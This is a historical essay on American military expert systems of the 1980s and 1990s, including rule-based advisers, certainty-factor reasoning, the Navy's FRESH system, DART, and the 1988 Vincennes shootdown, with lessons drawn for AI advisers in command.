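# Military Expert Systems of the 1980s and 1990s and Their Lessons for AI Advisers in Command

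## How a rule-based adviser worked and why commanders wanted one

A military expert system is a program that applies explicit if-then rules, taken from experienced officers or manuals, to reports about a military situation. A rule-based adviser is an expert system that makes recommendations to a commander or the commander's staff. The American armed forces and their contractors built many of these advisers in the 1980s and 1990s, for jobs as different as choosing which airfields to bomb and estimating where a Soviet army would attack. Staffs came to use a few every day and dropped many others. Since 2023, staffs have also been trying advisers built on large language models, which produce text from patterns learnt from a very large body of writing, so the record of the older programs is of practical interest again.

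### What a staff does, and why it wanted help

The commander of a large formation plans with a staff of officers, who work out what is happening (situation assessment), develop and compare several alternative plans, known as courses of action, and turn the one the commander picks into orders. Back, Barbone and colleagues (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe this work for a corps, a force of several divisions. They were eight lieutenant colonels at the US Army War College who supplied the military knowledge for an Army project to build a corps planning program. In their account, planners pick out the terrain that will matter, identify the enemy units of concern, and work out how those units would fight if terrain and weather did not limit them, relying largely on doctrine, a force's official account of how it fights. Planners then rule out what the terrain and weather prevent and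 choose the enemy's most probable course of action from what remains. Their own plan must counter that course of action and state who will do what, when, where, how and why. The work is continuous because any new report may upset it.

Officers complained most about lack of time. Fletcher (1988), in *Structure for a Knowledge-Based System to Estimate Soviet Tactics*, an Air Force master's thesis, described NATO staffs facing Soviet divisions trained to advance three times as fast as in the last year of the Second World War, while satellites and fast communications multiplied the reports to read. She quoted Lieutenant General John Cushman, a former commander of the 101st Airborne Division, who said that information was "pouring into the command post" faster than a staff could handle it. Cushman held that the side which senses, understands, decides and acts faster, and with better results, has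 a decisive advantage. Fletcher gave the example of air staffs, which planned a day ahead using one branch's estimate of enemy intentions. When weather or a failed mission upset the plan, other officers had a few hours to repair it, too little time to get a fresh estimate.

The Navy had begun in the late 1970s with something simpler than an expert system. The Office of Naval Research was funding a five-year programme of decision aids, programs that organise information or recommend an action to a person who decides. One of them, the Strike Outcome Calculator, predicted the results of an air strike that a planner had already drawn up. Garnero, Rowney and Ketchel (1978), in *Evolution and Preliminary Tests of the Strike Outcome Calculator (SOC)*, report that even a complicated change of plan took 15 or 20 minutes with the calculator, whereas a staff working by hand might have to redo every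 calculation. The evidence is thin, because SRI International, the research institute that built the calculator, also tested it and never fully carried out the fleet experiment it had designed. Still, the claim is modest and easy to believe, since computers do repeated arithmetic well.

A rule-based adviser was meant to help with judgement. Callero, Waterman and Kipps (1984) made the case for one in *TATR*, written at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force. They argued that the officers choosing targets at the outbreak of a war were unlikely to have much experience of doing so, and that the few experts were scattered across different posts. A program could collect what those experts knew and keep it ready for use. It would also need frequent changes, they added, because forces would have to learn how to fight the war while fighting it.

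Civilian results made a rule-based adviser for commanders look feasible. Roland and Shiman (2002) recount two examples in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the Pentagon research programme of that name. Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that an expert system for configuring computers saved it $40 million a year, and television news credited another with helping to find a molybdenum deposit, though neither job involved an opponent.

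### From reports to a recommendation

The main parts of an expert system are the knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and the inference engine, the procedure that applies the rules to the facts.

A design from the early 1980s for warning of enemy attacks shows what a military rule looked like. Kiremidjian, Clarkson and Lenat, in *Expert System for Tactical Indications and Warning (I&W) Analysis*, wanted a program that would reason as an intelligence analyst does, by first grouping many small reports into "indicators", classes of activity that signal a change in the threat. One of their rules decides whether the enemy's artillery is "well forward and massed". It requires that, within the last two hours:

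- all the division's own batteries are in place, and several batteries from outside the division have joined them;
- the guns stand close behind the front, within a third of their maximum range, and near several important friendly targets;
- a highly reliable imaging sensor supplied this information less than 30 minutes after the event;
- artillery radio traffic and the build-up of supplies have both increased.

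If all of this holds, the program marks the indicator as active "with high probability".

A report arrives in a fixed format that gives the place, the time, the type of sensor and a score for its reliability. In the paper's sample report, aerial or satellite imagery scores 80 out of 100, a prisoner's account 50 and a refugee's 30. The program stores the report as a set of facts, and the inference engine compares the "if" part of each rule with the stored facts. When every condition is met, the rule "fires" and its conclusion becomes a new fact, which may complete the conditions of another rule. The artillery rule, for instance, includes increases in radio traffic and supplies, which are indicators that other rules have to establish first. The engine continues until no more rules can fire.

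Forward chaining reasons from facts to whatever follows from them. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether the enemy will attack in the north. The engine looks for rules that would conclude "yes", treats each of their conditions as a smaller question, and asks the user when no rule can settle one. Forward chaining suits a warning system that must react to a stream of reports, while backward chaining suits a consultation. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections that Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s, used backward chaining. Many later designers adopted its methods.

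According to the chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, MYCIN's builders soon found that their physicians hedged, saying that a finding "suggests" a disease or "lends credence to" it. So the builders gave most rules a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1. This number expresses how far the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion, rather than the probability that the conclusion is true.

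An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose an adviser holds two rules:

- Rule 1: if bridging equipment is moving forward in the north, then the main attack will come in the north (0.6).
- Rule 2: if artillery is well forward and massed in the north, then the main attack will come in the north (0.5).

Reports confirm both conditions. Rule 1 fires and sets the certainty at 0.6, which leaves 0.4 of doubt. Rule 2 then removes half of that doubt:

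0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) is also 0.8. The factors multiply along a chain of rules. If a third rule, with a factor of 0.9, recommends moving the reserve north whenever the main attack is coming there, the recommendation has a factor of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When a rule requires several conditions at once, the engine uses the lowest factor among them.

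An officer who doubts the advice can ask for the rule trace, a list of the rules that fired and the facts that satisfied them. In this example, it would list rules 1, 2 and 3 and the two reports. The trace is a true record of the computation, and officers still want such a record. Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin, three Army researchers writing for the Modern War Institute, describe an officer at a workshop on AI-generated courses of action who worried about giving his commander a recommendation without being able to say why the machine had made it. They note that a language model will give reasons when asked, but that nobody yet knows whether those reasons are reliable.

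The rule trace shows that a rule fired, but not why anyone should believe the rule. A rule based on a chance association looks the same in the trace as one that states a cause or a definition. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, cite a remark by two of MYCIN's builders that a program made only of uniform rules cannot distinguish among the three.

### Getting the rules out of the officers

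Knowledge engineering means interviewing experts and turning what they know into rules. The War College officers first thought they could finish the corps planner in five months. They later accepted that a hand-built system might have 20 rules after its first year, that theirs might need 20,000 to 50,000, and that eight to twelve years was a reasonable time to allow.

The Army's computer scientists interviewed the officers by giving them a scenario for a corps offensive and asking them to justify each step of their plan, then to justify the justification. Choosing one division's zone of action could take a long discussion. Experts leave out steps because they no longer notice taking them. Back and colleagues quote a RAND team that had built an expert system on terrorism and had learnt that asking experts to write down their rules did not work. The team succeeded by discussing a real event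 that interested the experts, asking for an opinion, and continuing to ask why.

MYCIN's 475 rules took twenty person-years, according to Roland and Shiman. At that rate, even the lower estimate for the corps planner comes to more than 800 person-years. Better tools would have reduced the figure, though probably not enough for a single project to manage. The sources of the rules were also inconsistent. Officers put different values on the same planning factors and did not always follow current doctrine, and each year a new class of students started afresh. The project team expected users to get bad rules removed when they saw bad results. This can work where results come back quickly, as they do in a hospital, but a corps headquarters in peacetime gets them only from exercises.

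The certainty factors were even less reliable. In MYCIN they clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, which suggests that the doctors were mostly choosing between "strong" and "weak". Some factors also mixed danger with likelihood. The rule about one bacterium in burned patients, for example, carried extra weight because that infection often kills. An officer could easily give an attack on an open flank a higher number for the same reason, and a commander who later read that number as a forecast would overestimate the chance of an attack.

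### A staged attack and an unforeseen one

Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, worked out what the combining formula assumes. Each certainty factor corresponds to a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. For a positive factor the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − factor), so 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5 and 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Their product is 5, which converts back to the combined factor of 0.8. A ratio of 5 should raise a staff's estimate of the chance of a northern attack from one in three to about 71 per cent.

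Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, once it is known whether the attack is coming in the north, seeing the bridging equipment does not change the probability that the guns will be there. Heckerman uses the Chernobyl reactor accident to illustrate the error of assuming this independence when it does not hold. Radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths should raise belief a good deal, but much less if all three come from one source, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

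A deception plan is a common source of this kind. Suppose the enemy intends to attack in the south and puts bridging equipment and guns in the north for NATO's sensors to find. Both reports are accurate, both rules fire, and the adviser again shows 0.8, with the same trace as for a real attack. If the enemy would stage this display wherever it planned to attack, the observations are equally probable whether or not the attack comes in the north, so the ratio is 1 and the correct certainty is 0. Staging more signs increases the error, because the total climbs quickly. Four signs worth 0.5 each bring it to 0.94. A researcher studying certainty factors for a program that interpreted sonar signals first pointed out this rapid climb to MYCIN's builders. They never changed the formula to slow it, because the problem had not become serious in medicine. MYCIN also had to produce only a group of leading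 diagnoses, and its builders conceded that they would have had reason to doubt the method if it had needed the single best one. An adviser predicting where the main attack will come does need to pick the single best answer.

To catch the trick, the rules would have had to account for how pieces of evidence interact. Heckerman shows that doing this accurately within this scheme takes a separate rule for every combination of observations, and ten yes-or-no observations have 1,024 combinations. Kiremidjian and colleagues proposed to reduce the danger by checking each indicator against the others expected in the same attack. This should expose a careless deception, but not one that stages the whole sequence. Fletcher's prototype took every report as true until another contradicted it or the user told the program to ignore it. She assumed that the staff had already screened out suspected misinformation,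 which is hard to reconcile with her abstract's claim that the design is robust against Soviet deception. Researchers later moved to Bayesian networks, which represent common causes explicitly, but someone still has to think of the deception and include it in the network.

If the enemy does something nobody foresaw, such as sending light infantry through a southern forest that every manual describes as impassable, no rule fires because none mentions it. The certainty of a southern attack stays at 0, as it would on a quiet day. Fletcher's prototype did not even cover all of Soviet doctrine, only six of its at least sixteen manoeuvres. A single weak report from the forest might not have helped either. MYCIN ignored many conditions whose certainty was 0.2 or less, to avoid asking the user pointless questions, and a military program with the same cut-off would discard such a report before any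 rule could use it.

This weakness is called brittleness, a sharp loss of performance, often without warning, when a case falls outside what a system was built for. The invented adviser gives a staged attack the same score as a real one and produces nothing about the forest.

Automation bias is the human error of relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the available evidence. For example, an officer might send the reserve north because of the 0.8 without asking why patrols have found no infantry behind the guns, or stop watching the forest because the adviser reports nothing there.

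### Advisers, displays and weapons

When judging the evidence, it helps to distinguish three kinds of military computers involved in decisions, because people often speak of them as if they were the same.

The RAND program TATR (tactical air target recommender) recommended targets on enemy airfields. It rated each target as excellent, very good, good or unrecommended, and ranked the airfields by how far an attack would cut the number of flights they could launch in a day. In one illustration, strikes on five parts of an airfield reduce its capacity from 640 flights a day to 238. The program worked only at a user's direction, and the user could change its list, the weapons or the rules and have it plan again.

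A display shows where units are, how strong they are and perhaps where an aircraft will be in five minutes if it holds its course, but leaves the viewer to draw conclusions. One of the War College officers observed that most of the Army's supposed artificial intelligence for command consisted of such displays, which were useful and fast but did no reasoning.

The Navy's Aegis air-defence system and the Army's Patriot missile batteries both have modes in which the computer selects a target and fires unless a person intervenes. Someone may notice a mistaken engagement, but they have only seconds to do so, compared with hours for a mistaken recommendation about a corps plan. The cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an airliner in 1988, had displays and a weapon system of this type but no expert system advising its captain, so the case is only indirectly relevant to rule-based advisers.

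The limits on a computer's role can shift with use. The same War College officer wanted computers confined to "assisting" decisions and thought the Army would most likely insist on human review of whatever the machine decided. But he also saw that if a commander has to keep stopping the program to check its data and conclusions, the whole process may take longer than the manual one it replaced.

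## The first advisers in fleet and transport headquarters, 1983 to 1991

The Strategic Computing programme put rule-based advisers into a working fleet headquarters. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, planned it in 1983 to run for ten years. DARPA wanted faster chips, computers with many processors working at once, and artificial intelligence to run on them. It also promised the Army an unmanned scout vehicle, the Air Force a Pilot's Associate to help pilots fly and fight, and the Navy a battle-management system for its commanders.

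### What DARPA promised, and why

The naval system was supposed to estimate the strength of both sides' forces and how uncertain each estimate was, suggest strikes, simulate them, draft the operations plan and explain its reasoning. DARPA's planners thought it would need about 20,000 rules and a computer running 10 billion instructions a second. Expert systems of the day held about 2,000 rules. The plan therefore relied on much faster computers and on much faster knowledge engineering than MYCIN's builders had managed.

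Roland and Shiman trace the choice of applications to an argument inside DARPA about how to get funding. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to improve the technology on a broad front and see what uses became possible. In his draft of May 1983, he allotted applications only $130.5 million of the $689 million he proposed for the first phase. His superior, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress would not approve that much money without a clear military benefit. While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper told a colleague, Lynn Conway, to rewrite the plan. In the October version, the applications came first and set the requirements for everything else.

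Cooper also played on fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. He thought the Japanese were well behind, but he later admitted that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December.

Two members of a Defense Science Board panel that reviewed the military uses in 1984 had doubts. Robert Everett, president of the MITRE Corporation, thought the forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, thought the plan favoured glamorous projects over feasible ones. Roland and Shiman similarly complain that neither Kahn nor Cooper paid much attention to what the services wanted.

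The programme ended quietly on 30 June 1993, after DARPA had spent $1.0 billion. Budget cuts and a rapid turnover of managers had damaged it, and by then the agency was pursuing computing speed instead of machine intelligence. Speech recognition and language processing had met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. Expert systems were among the biggest disappointments, because researchers failed to combine the various methods of reasoning in one general program to which any organisation could add its own rules. The Navy got working advisers, but contractors had to build each one for a particular job.

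### The test bed at Pearl Harbor

DARPA and the Navy planned five cooperating expert systems for the Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. They tried out the systems in a test bed, a copy of the working environment where people can use a system before anyone relies on it. An essay by the Good Science Project, a research-policy group, describes the arrangement, quoting Roland and Shiman. The test bed was in a room near the operational headquarters and received the same real data, but engineers isolated it so that nothing done there could affect real ships. Experienced naval officers and technicians used the programs under working conditions and told the developers what needed to change.

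The computers arrived in 1985 and the test bed was running by March 1986. In June, the developers installed the first of the five programs, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), which helped the staff monitor the readiness of ships and find replacements for those that broke down. Texas Instruments and a smaller firm, BTG, built it at a cost of about $10 million.

The most useful account of the program is *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)* (Sherwood, 1988), a master's thesis by a naval supply officer who visited Pearl Harbor for his research. Sherwood explains that a knowledge engineer from Texas Instruments interviewed officers on the fleet staff. The developers took one small question at a time, such as whether ship A could replace ship B, and gave the officers a working answer before starting the next. New software arrived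 every 45 to 90 days.

This suited a fleet headquarters better than it would have suited an Army corps, which has only exercises to learn from in peacetime. Ships break down and need replacing even in peacetime, so the officers at Pearl Harbor had new cases to try every week and could tell fairly soon when the advice was poor.

### How FRESH dealt with a broken radar

*Task-Oriented, Naturally Elicited Speech (TONE) Database for the Force Requirements Expert System* (Larson, 1988) describes three main functions of FRESH. The system alerted the staff when a ship's condition left the fleet short of something it needed, recommended a remedy if the user asked for one, and calculated how much fuel the remedy would use.

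FRESH produced the alert by simply comparing the ratings in ships' reports with a table of thresholds that the user could change. Navy ships report their combat readiness on a scale where C3 means marginally ready and C4 means not ready, and they send a separate report when important equipment fails. If a ship fell short of the threshold for its main mission, FRESH put it on a list for the staff's daily meeting.

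A test scenario written for the program shows what could happen next. In March 1987 the cruiser *Worden* is about to leave Pearl Harbor for a passage through the Sea of Japan, which requires a particular air-search radar. The ship reports that this radar has failed. The duty officer can ask FRESH:

- how long the repair should take;
- which other cruisers in Pearl Harbor carry the same radar;
- whether the radar on one of them, the *Halsey*, is working;
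- how much fuel the *Halsey* has, and what it is due to do next.

The officer could also ask directly for a replacement. FRESH then ranked the candidates by their ability to carry out the mission and explained the ranking. It accounted for a Navy rule that ships should spend no more than six months deployed and then twelve months operating from their home port. For each candidate, it could estimate the fuel needed to reach the area and list the commitments the ship would miss. Officers could test a hypothetical case, such as the loss of a second cruiser, without altering the real records.

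Sherwood thought FRESH was best at this kind of question. It was much weaker at producing five-year schedules. It needed the quarterly schedules as a starting point, which the staff still drew up by hand over weeks or months. It also planned each battle group around the maintenance of its largest ship, usually a carrier, although a destroyer needs its overhauls at other times. The resulting schedule might suit the destroyer for the first year but was not very reliable after that.

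### The figure of 90 minutes

The best-known claim about FRESH is that by 1987 it did in 90 minutes what usually took the fleet staff fifteen hours. The Good Science Project repeats the figure and considers it better than a paper result because the program was already running on the headquarters' own data. The figure comes from Roland and Shiman, whose notes cite DARPA's annual reports and its 1987 plan for the programme for that part of their history. So it goes back to DARPA, which was funding FRESH and needed successes to show Congress.

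The tenfold saving refers to the time taken over certain staff tasks with and without the program. Roland and Shiman's sentence on the subject does not identify the tasks, the number of trials, or the number of officers involved, and it does not compare the quality of the answers. The figure may well be right for some task on some occasion, but it is not the result of a known experiment.

Sherwood offers some independent support. He watched officers at Pearl Harbor deal with reports of broken equipment and wrote that work which had taken several hours by hand now took minutes. He was an enthusiast and gave no exact times, but the saving is easy to believe given how slow the manual work was. At the Atlantic Fleet's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, which had no such program, officers looked up which ships were near the disabled one, checked each ship's schedule, and relied on memory or paper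 records for what equipment it carried. Finding a replacement could take several people a full working day.

Neither comparison includes the labour of keeping the program supplied with data. The test bed's "live" data were live only in part, as Sherwood's list of the sources in early 1988 shows:

| Information | How it reached FRESH | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of American and unfriendly forces | Computer link | As reports came in |
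| Readiness ratings | Military command network | Every six hours |
| Breakdown and movement reports | Typed in by hand | As reports came in |
| Weapons aboard, quarterly schedules | Magnetic tape | Twice a week |
| Equipment fitted to each ship | Magnetic tape | Every three to five months |

The equipment records were the worst of these. The Navy laboratory that supplied them had assumed that every ship of a class carried the same equipment as the first one built. The office that kept the Navy's master file thought that, five years after construction of a class began, the later ships shared at most half of the first ship's equipment. An officer who asked FRESH which cruisers had a given radar might therefore get the wrong ships. The database also contained duplicates and blanks. When an answer looked wrong, the developers could not easily tell whether the rules or the data were at fault,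 which nearly doubled the time it took to find the error.

Reports of how much the Navy used FRESH differ too. According to Roland and Shiman, by 1987 the fleet was using it routinely to monitor the readiness of its ships. Sherwood, writing in March 1988, called its real-time operational use "very limited" and said it was used mainly to produce the daily list of alerts. Both accounts can be true, since producing a list every morning is routine use, but this is a modest use for a system that was supposed to change how a fleet made decisions.

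The list showed that a ship was in trouble but not why, so someone had to ask. FRESH could monitor a ship's secondary missions, but the staff had set thresholds only for the main one. An anti-submarine ship could therefore lose much of its ability to do something else without appearing on the list. An officer who took a short list as proof of a healthy fleet would have made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not report it.

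### Moving FRESH to another fleet

Sherwood's main question was what the Navy would have to change in order to install FRESH at Norfolk. On the input side he found almost nothing, because the program read reports that every Navy ship sends in the same format. The Atlantic staff did want changes to the output:

- new schedules that went automatically to the ships affected (six person-months);
- more detailed maps for the short routes of the Mediterranean (three);
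- ships of the NATO allies as possible replacements (nine to twelve);
- a way to include or leave out each ally, in case some stayed out of a crisis (six).

He estimated the whole job at 27 person-months or more. That looks small for a program that had cost about $10 million, and it would suggest that FRESH was only loosely tied to Pearl Harbor.

But the estimate covers only the program's inputs and outputs. Sherwood deliberately left the rules alone, though they came from the Pacific staff. He noted that the Pacific headquarters kept more control over ships' schedules, while the Atlantic left more to lower commands. A rule about when headquarters should divert a cruiser might therefore suit Pearl Harbor but not Norfolk. Finding out would have meant interviewing the Atlantic officers and repeating the slow work of knowledge engineering.

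The estimate was also rough. Texas Instruments would not quote a price without a contract, so Sherwood used his own judgement. He had no money to visit Norfolk and relied on letters and telephone calls. The officers there told him they could give him only limited help because they were so busy rescheduling ships by hand.

### CASES and the program aboard the *Carl Vinson*

DARPA had promised five cooperating advisers, and FRESH was well ahead of the others. Work on the second, CASES (the Capabilities Requirements Assessment Expert System), did not begin until August 1987, nearly a year late. Roland and Shiman think budget problems probably caused the delay. FRESH dealt with individual ships and their commitments, while CASES was to assess what the fleet could do and what it would need. Work on the other three programs did not start until 1988, when FRESH was in use and CASES was still being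 built.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a separate program, the Combat Action Team, as a prototype for shipboard battle management. The Navy installed it on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986, and exercises that May convinced the Navy that it was useful. The carrier received an improved version in August and took it on a six-month tour of the western Pacific. The program still could not keep up with events in real time, so the tour is better evidence of the Navy's interest than of the program's usefulness in combat.

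Secrecy made the work harder. The Carnegie Mellon researchers did not have or want security clearances, so they could not see much of the knowledge they were supposed to be organising. They developed the program on invented data and guessed what the real data would look like. Twice a year they sent a new version to a Navy laboratory in San Diego, which added the secret material and then removed it before sending the program back. Navy staff made up for some of these difficulties by spending long periods in Pittsburgh.

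FRESH had a similar difficulty because its database was Top Secret. In August 1986 its developers demonstrated it with a program that accepted questions in ordinary English and recognised about 5,000 words. Two years later, Larson reported that FRESH still lacked a good way for officers to communicate with it. To help design a spoken interface, she asked officers to put questions to an unclassified imitation of the database and collected more than 600 words that they used. This was sensible, but it could not show how a watch officer would question the real system during a crisis.

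### DART and the Gulf crisis

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) helped American planners organise the movement of forces during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. The plan for a large deployment is essentially a very long list of units and cargoes, each with its starting place, arrival deadline and the ship or aircraft that will carry it. Changing one entry can disrupt many others. DART let planners edit the list on a screen and simulate the transport, so they could see early whether a unit would arrive late or a port would have too few ships. The planner proposed a plan and the computer worked out its consequences, much as with the Navy's Strike Outcome Calculator of the 1970s.

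DART is famous for the often repeated claim that it repaid everything DARPA had spent on artificial intelligence. Roland and Shiman write more cautiously that DART "is said to" have contributed enough to the war to justify what Strategic Computing spent on artificial intelligence, and they give no source or sum.

Justifying an expense is also different from repaying it. Someone who thinks a quicker build-up in Saudi Arabia was worth a few hundred million dollars can reasonably call the research justified, and financial accounts cannot disprove that judgement. Showing that DART repaid the money would require knowing how the deployment would have gone without it, which ships and flights it saved, and what those would have cost. The planners would presumably have moved the army anyway, with more overtime and more mistakes. It is fair to conclude that DART was useful in a real emergency, which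 was true of few of the programme's products, but not that it repaid the money.

### Why these programs found users

FRESH and DART each had a limited task. FRESH found ships in trouble and other ships that could take their place, but it did not plan naval campaigns. Nearly all the information it needed was in reports that the Navy already collected. DART dealt with loads, dates and transport.

Their outputs were also easy to check. An officer who doubted that the *Halsey* could replace the *Worden* could look at the *Halsey*'s schedule and ask its crew whether the radar worked. These checks were important because bad equipment records made FRESH annoying to use and sometimes wrong. The staff could easily catch many of the errors before a ship sailed. Staff have no comparable check for a forecast of where an enemy army will attack.

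Having users close by probably mattered as much as the technology. Goodman's *Annual Scheduling of Atlantic Fleet Naval Combatants* had already shown that ordinary mathematics could produce a fleet schedule without any expert's rules. He treated the fleet's 1983 schedule, with 111 ships and 19 major events, as a problem of choosing ship assignments that together met every requirement, and a mainframe computer solved it in 84 seconds. Yet when Sherwood looked at the Atlantic Fleet in 1988, its staff still built schedules by hand at a quarterly conference where the commands brought their requests. Goodman had a bounded task, real data and an answer that anyone could check, but no room next to the headquarters where the schedulers could try his program, complain about it and get a new version two months later.

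That comparison is limited because planning an annual schedule is a different job from finding a same-day substitute for a broken ship. A willing customer also cannot be the whole explanation. The Air Force put money and people into the Pilot's Associate and never got it into service, while the Army worked closely with the developers of AirLand Battle Management, which was meant to help a corps plan its battles. Both programs had to cope with an enemy's moves, and the Pilot's Associate had to do so in seconds.

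FRESH and DART had hours to work and reasoned mostly about their own side. Captains may report faults late or describe them badly, but they are not trying to mislead the fleet staff. The naval system that DARPA described in 1983 would have assessed the enemy's forces and proposed strikes against them. Over the next eight years, staffs mostly adopted the parts that did work a few careful officers could have done by hand, given enough time.

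## The Vincennes shootdown of 1988 and what it shows about automation

An officer who doubted an answer from FRESH could call the ship concerned and ask. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had less than five minutes to decide whether an aircraft approaching them over the Persian Gulf meant to attack. They mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

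The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers, displays and missiles that could track several hundred ships and aircraft at once. Aegis had a few if-then rules that the crew could switch on, such as one that labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots, but it was not an expert system advising on strategy. The crew had to work out what type of aircraft Aegis was tracking. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted afterwards that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do this.

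The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty wrote it within four weeks with a team of seven officers, who compared the ship's computer tapes with the crew's testimony. Fogarty was not an outsider, since he served on the staff of Central Command, which ran American operations in the Gulf. The tapes are the best reason to rely on his report, because they contradict much of what the crew said in its own defence.

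### From take-off to launch

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980 and were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, where the US Navy had begun escorting tankers. Early on 3 July an American frigate, the *Elmer Montgomery*, saw 13 Iranian gunboats, some of which were challenging merchant ships. At 06:15 GMT the crew of a helicopter from the *Vincennes* reported that one group of boats was firing at them. The *Vincennes* and the *Montgomery* headed for the boats at high speed. The two ships opened fire at 06:43 with permission from Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force.

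Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Aegis detected it at 47 miles (all distances here are in nautical miles), and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as a standing order required for every aircraft coming out of Iran.

The identification supervisor, an enlisted man at one of the consoles, looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it, although the schedule listed Flight 655 every Sunday and Tuesday and this was a Sunday. In the short history *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical office, blames the dark control room, confusion over time zones and the flight's late departure. Ships in the Gulf also had little practice with these schedules, because the task force had first distributed the schedules on 28 June.

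The supervisor next queried the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers a coded signal with its own code. All aircraft can answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. At about 06:50 his instrument showed a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator labeled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain.

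In the same minute a shell jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear on the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

The crew had begun radio warnings at 06:49. The Department of Defense report lists five on a military emergency frequency and four on the civil one, while Cox counts seven and three. Nobody answered. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the emergency frequency. The warnings also did not clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for. The ship could not easily call the airport's controllers, because American ships in the Gulf had only one radio for civil frequencies and retuning it could take an hour.

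At 06:51 Captain Will Rogers told Less that he would fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. About then an officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. When the aircraft reached 20 miles he held his fire, because the ship had picked up none of the radar signals a fighter would normally give off.

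When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, the enlisted man who kept the officers informed about air contacts, began reporting over the internal circuit that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, about 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit Flight 655 at a distance of 8 miles and an altitude of 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing inside its airway.

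### What the tapes recorded and what the crew remembered

According to the tapes, Flight 655 climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. It never flew faster than 385 knots, and Aegis received nothing from its transponder except the civil code that the control tower had assigned. Several of the crew remembered a different flight:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude that crew members remembered (feet) |
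|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 | 12,000 (air tracker) |
| 15 miles | about 11,000 | 11,000 (tactical information coordinator); 7,700 (an air controller) |
| 10 miles | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling (tactical information coordinator); 7,800 (air tracker) |
| 8 miles, at impact | 13,500 | 7,000 (missile supervisor) |

Two men also remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots.

The right-hand column is testimony given days later. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School review of the rival accounts, points out that the ship did not record its internal voice circuits, so nobody can check what the men said to one another. Some of the low altitudes probably date from after the missiles hit. Fogarty's team found that one supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet matched the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after impact.

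The recorded radio warnings are better evidence, because the crew read out the aircraft's course, speed and usually its altitude as they gave each warning. On the military frequency, the air tracker gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 9,000, and in the last minute he gave its speed as 385 knots. All these figures agree with the tapes, so at least one man had correct data on his console and read it aloud. Yet he later remembered the altitudes differently, testifying that he had seen the aircraft at 12,000 feet and then at 7,800. He said he had been unable to get the second number out of his mind.

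However, the false reports of a descent cannot all have come from faulty memory. The coordinator admitted making them before the launch, and the officer who advised Rogers on air defence said that he heard them and passed them on. Fogarty suggested as one possibility that the coordinator called out only the falling distance, "eleven", "ten", "nine", and his listeners took these numbers for thousands of feet. Or the coordinator may have confused distance with altitude on his own screen. Both explanations are guesses, because there is no recording of the circuit.

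### Altitude, the range gate and the track number

The first design problem was that the large screens did not show altitude. The captain and his senior officers faced four of these screens, each 42 inches square, which could show only a contact's position, course and speed. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small read-out at each console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to read the number, remember it and look again. Fogarty recommended making altitude available on the large screens, and Crowe wanted them to show whether a contact was ascending or descending.

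The mistaken transponder reading may have come from the range gate, a setting that limits the instrument to replies from a chosen distance. When the identification supervisor selected Flight 655, the gate was over Bandar Abbas. It did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Unusual weather that day carried radio signals much farther than normal, so a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have sent the Mode II reply that the supervisor attributed to the airliner. The tapes show where the gate was but do not identify the parked aircraft, and General George Crist, the head of Central Command, called this explanation plausible but unverified.

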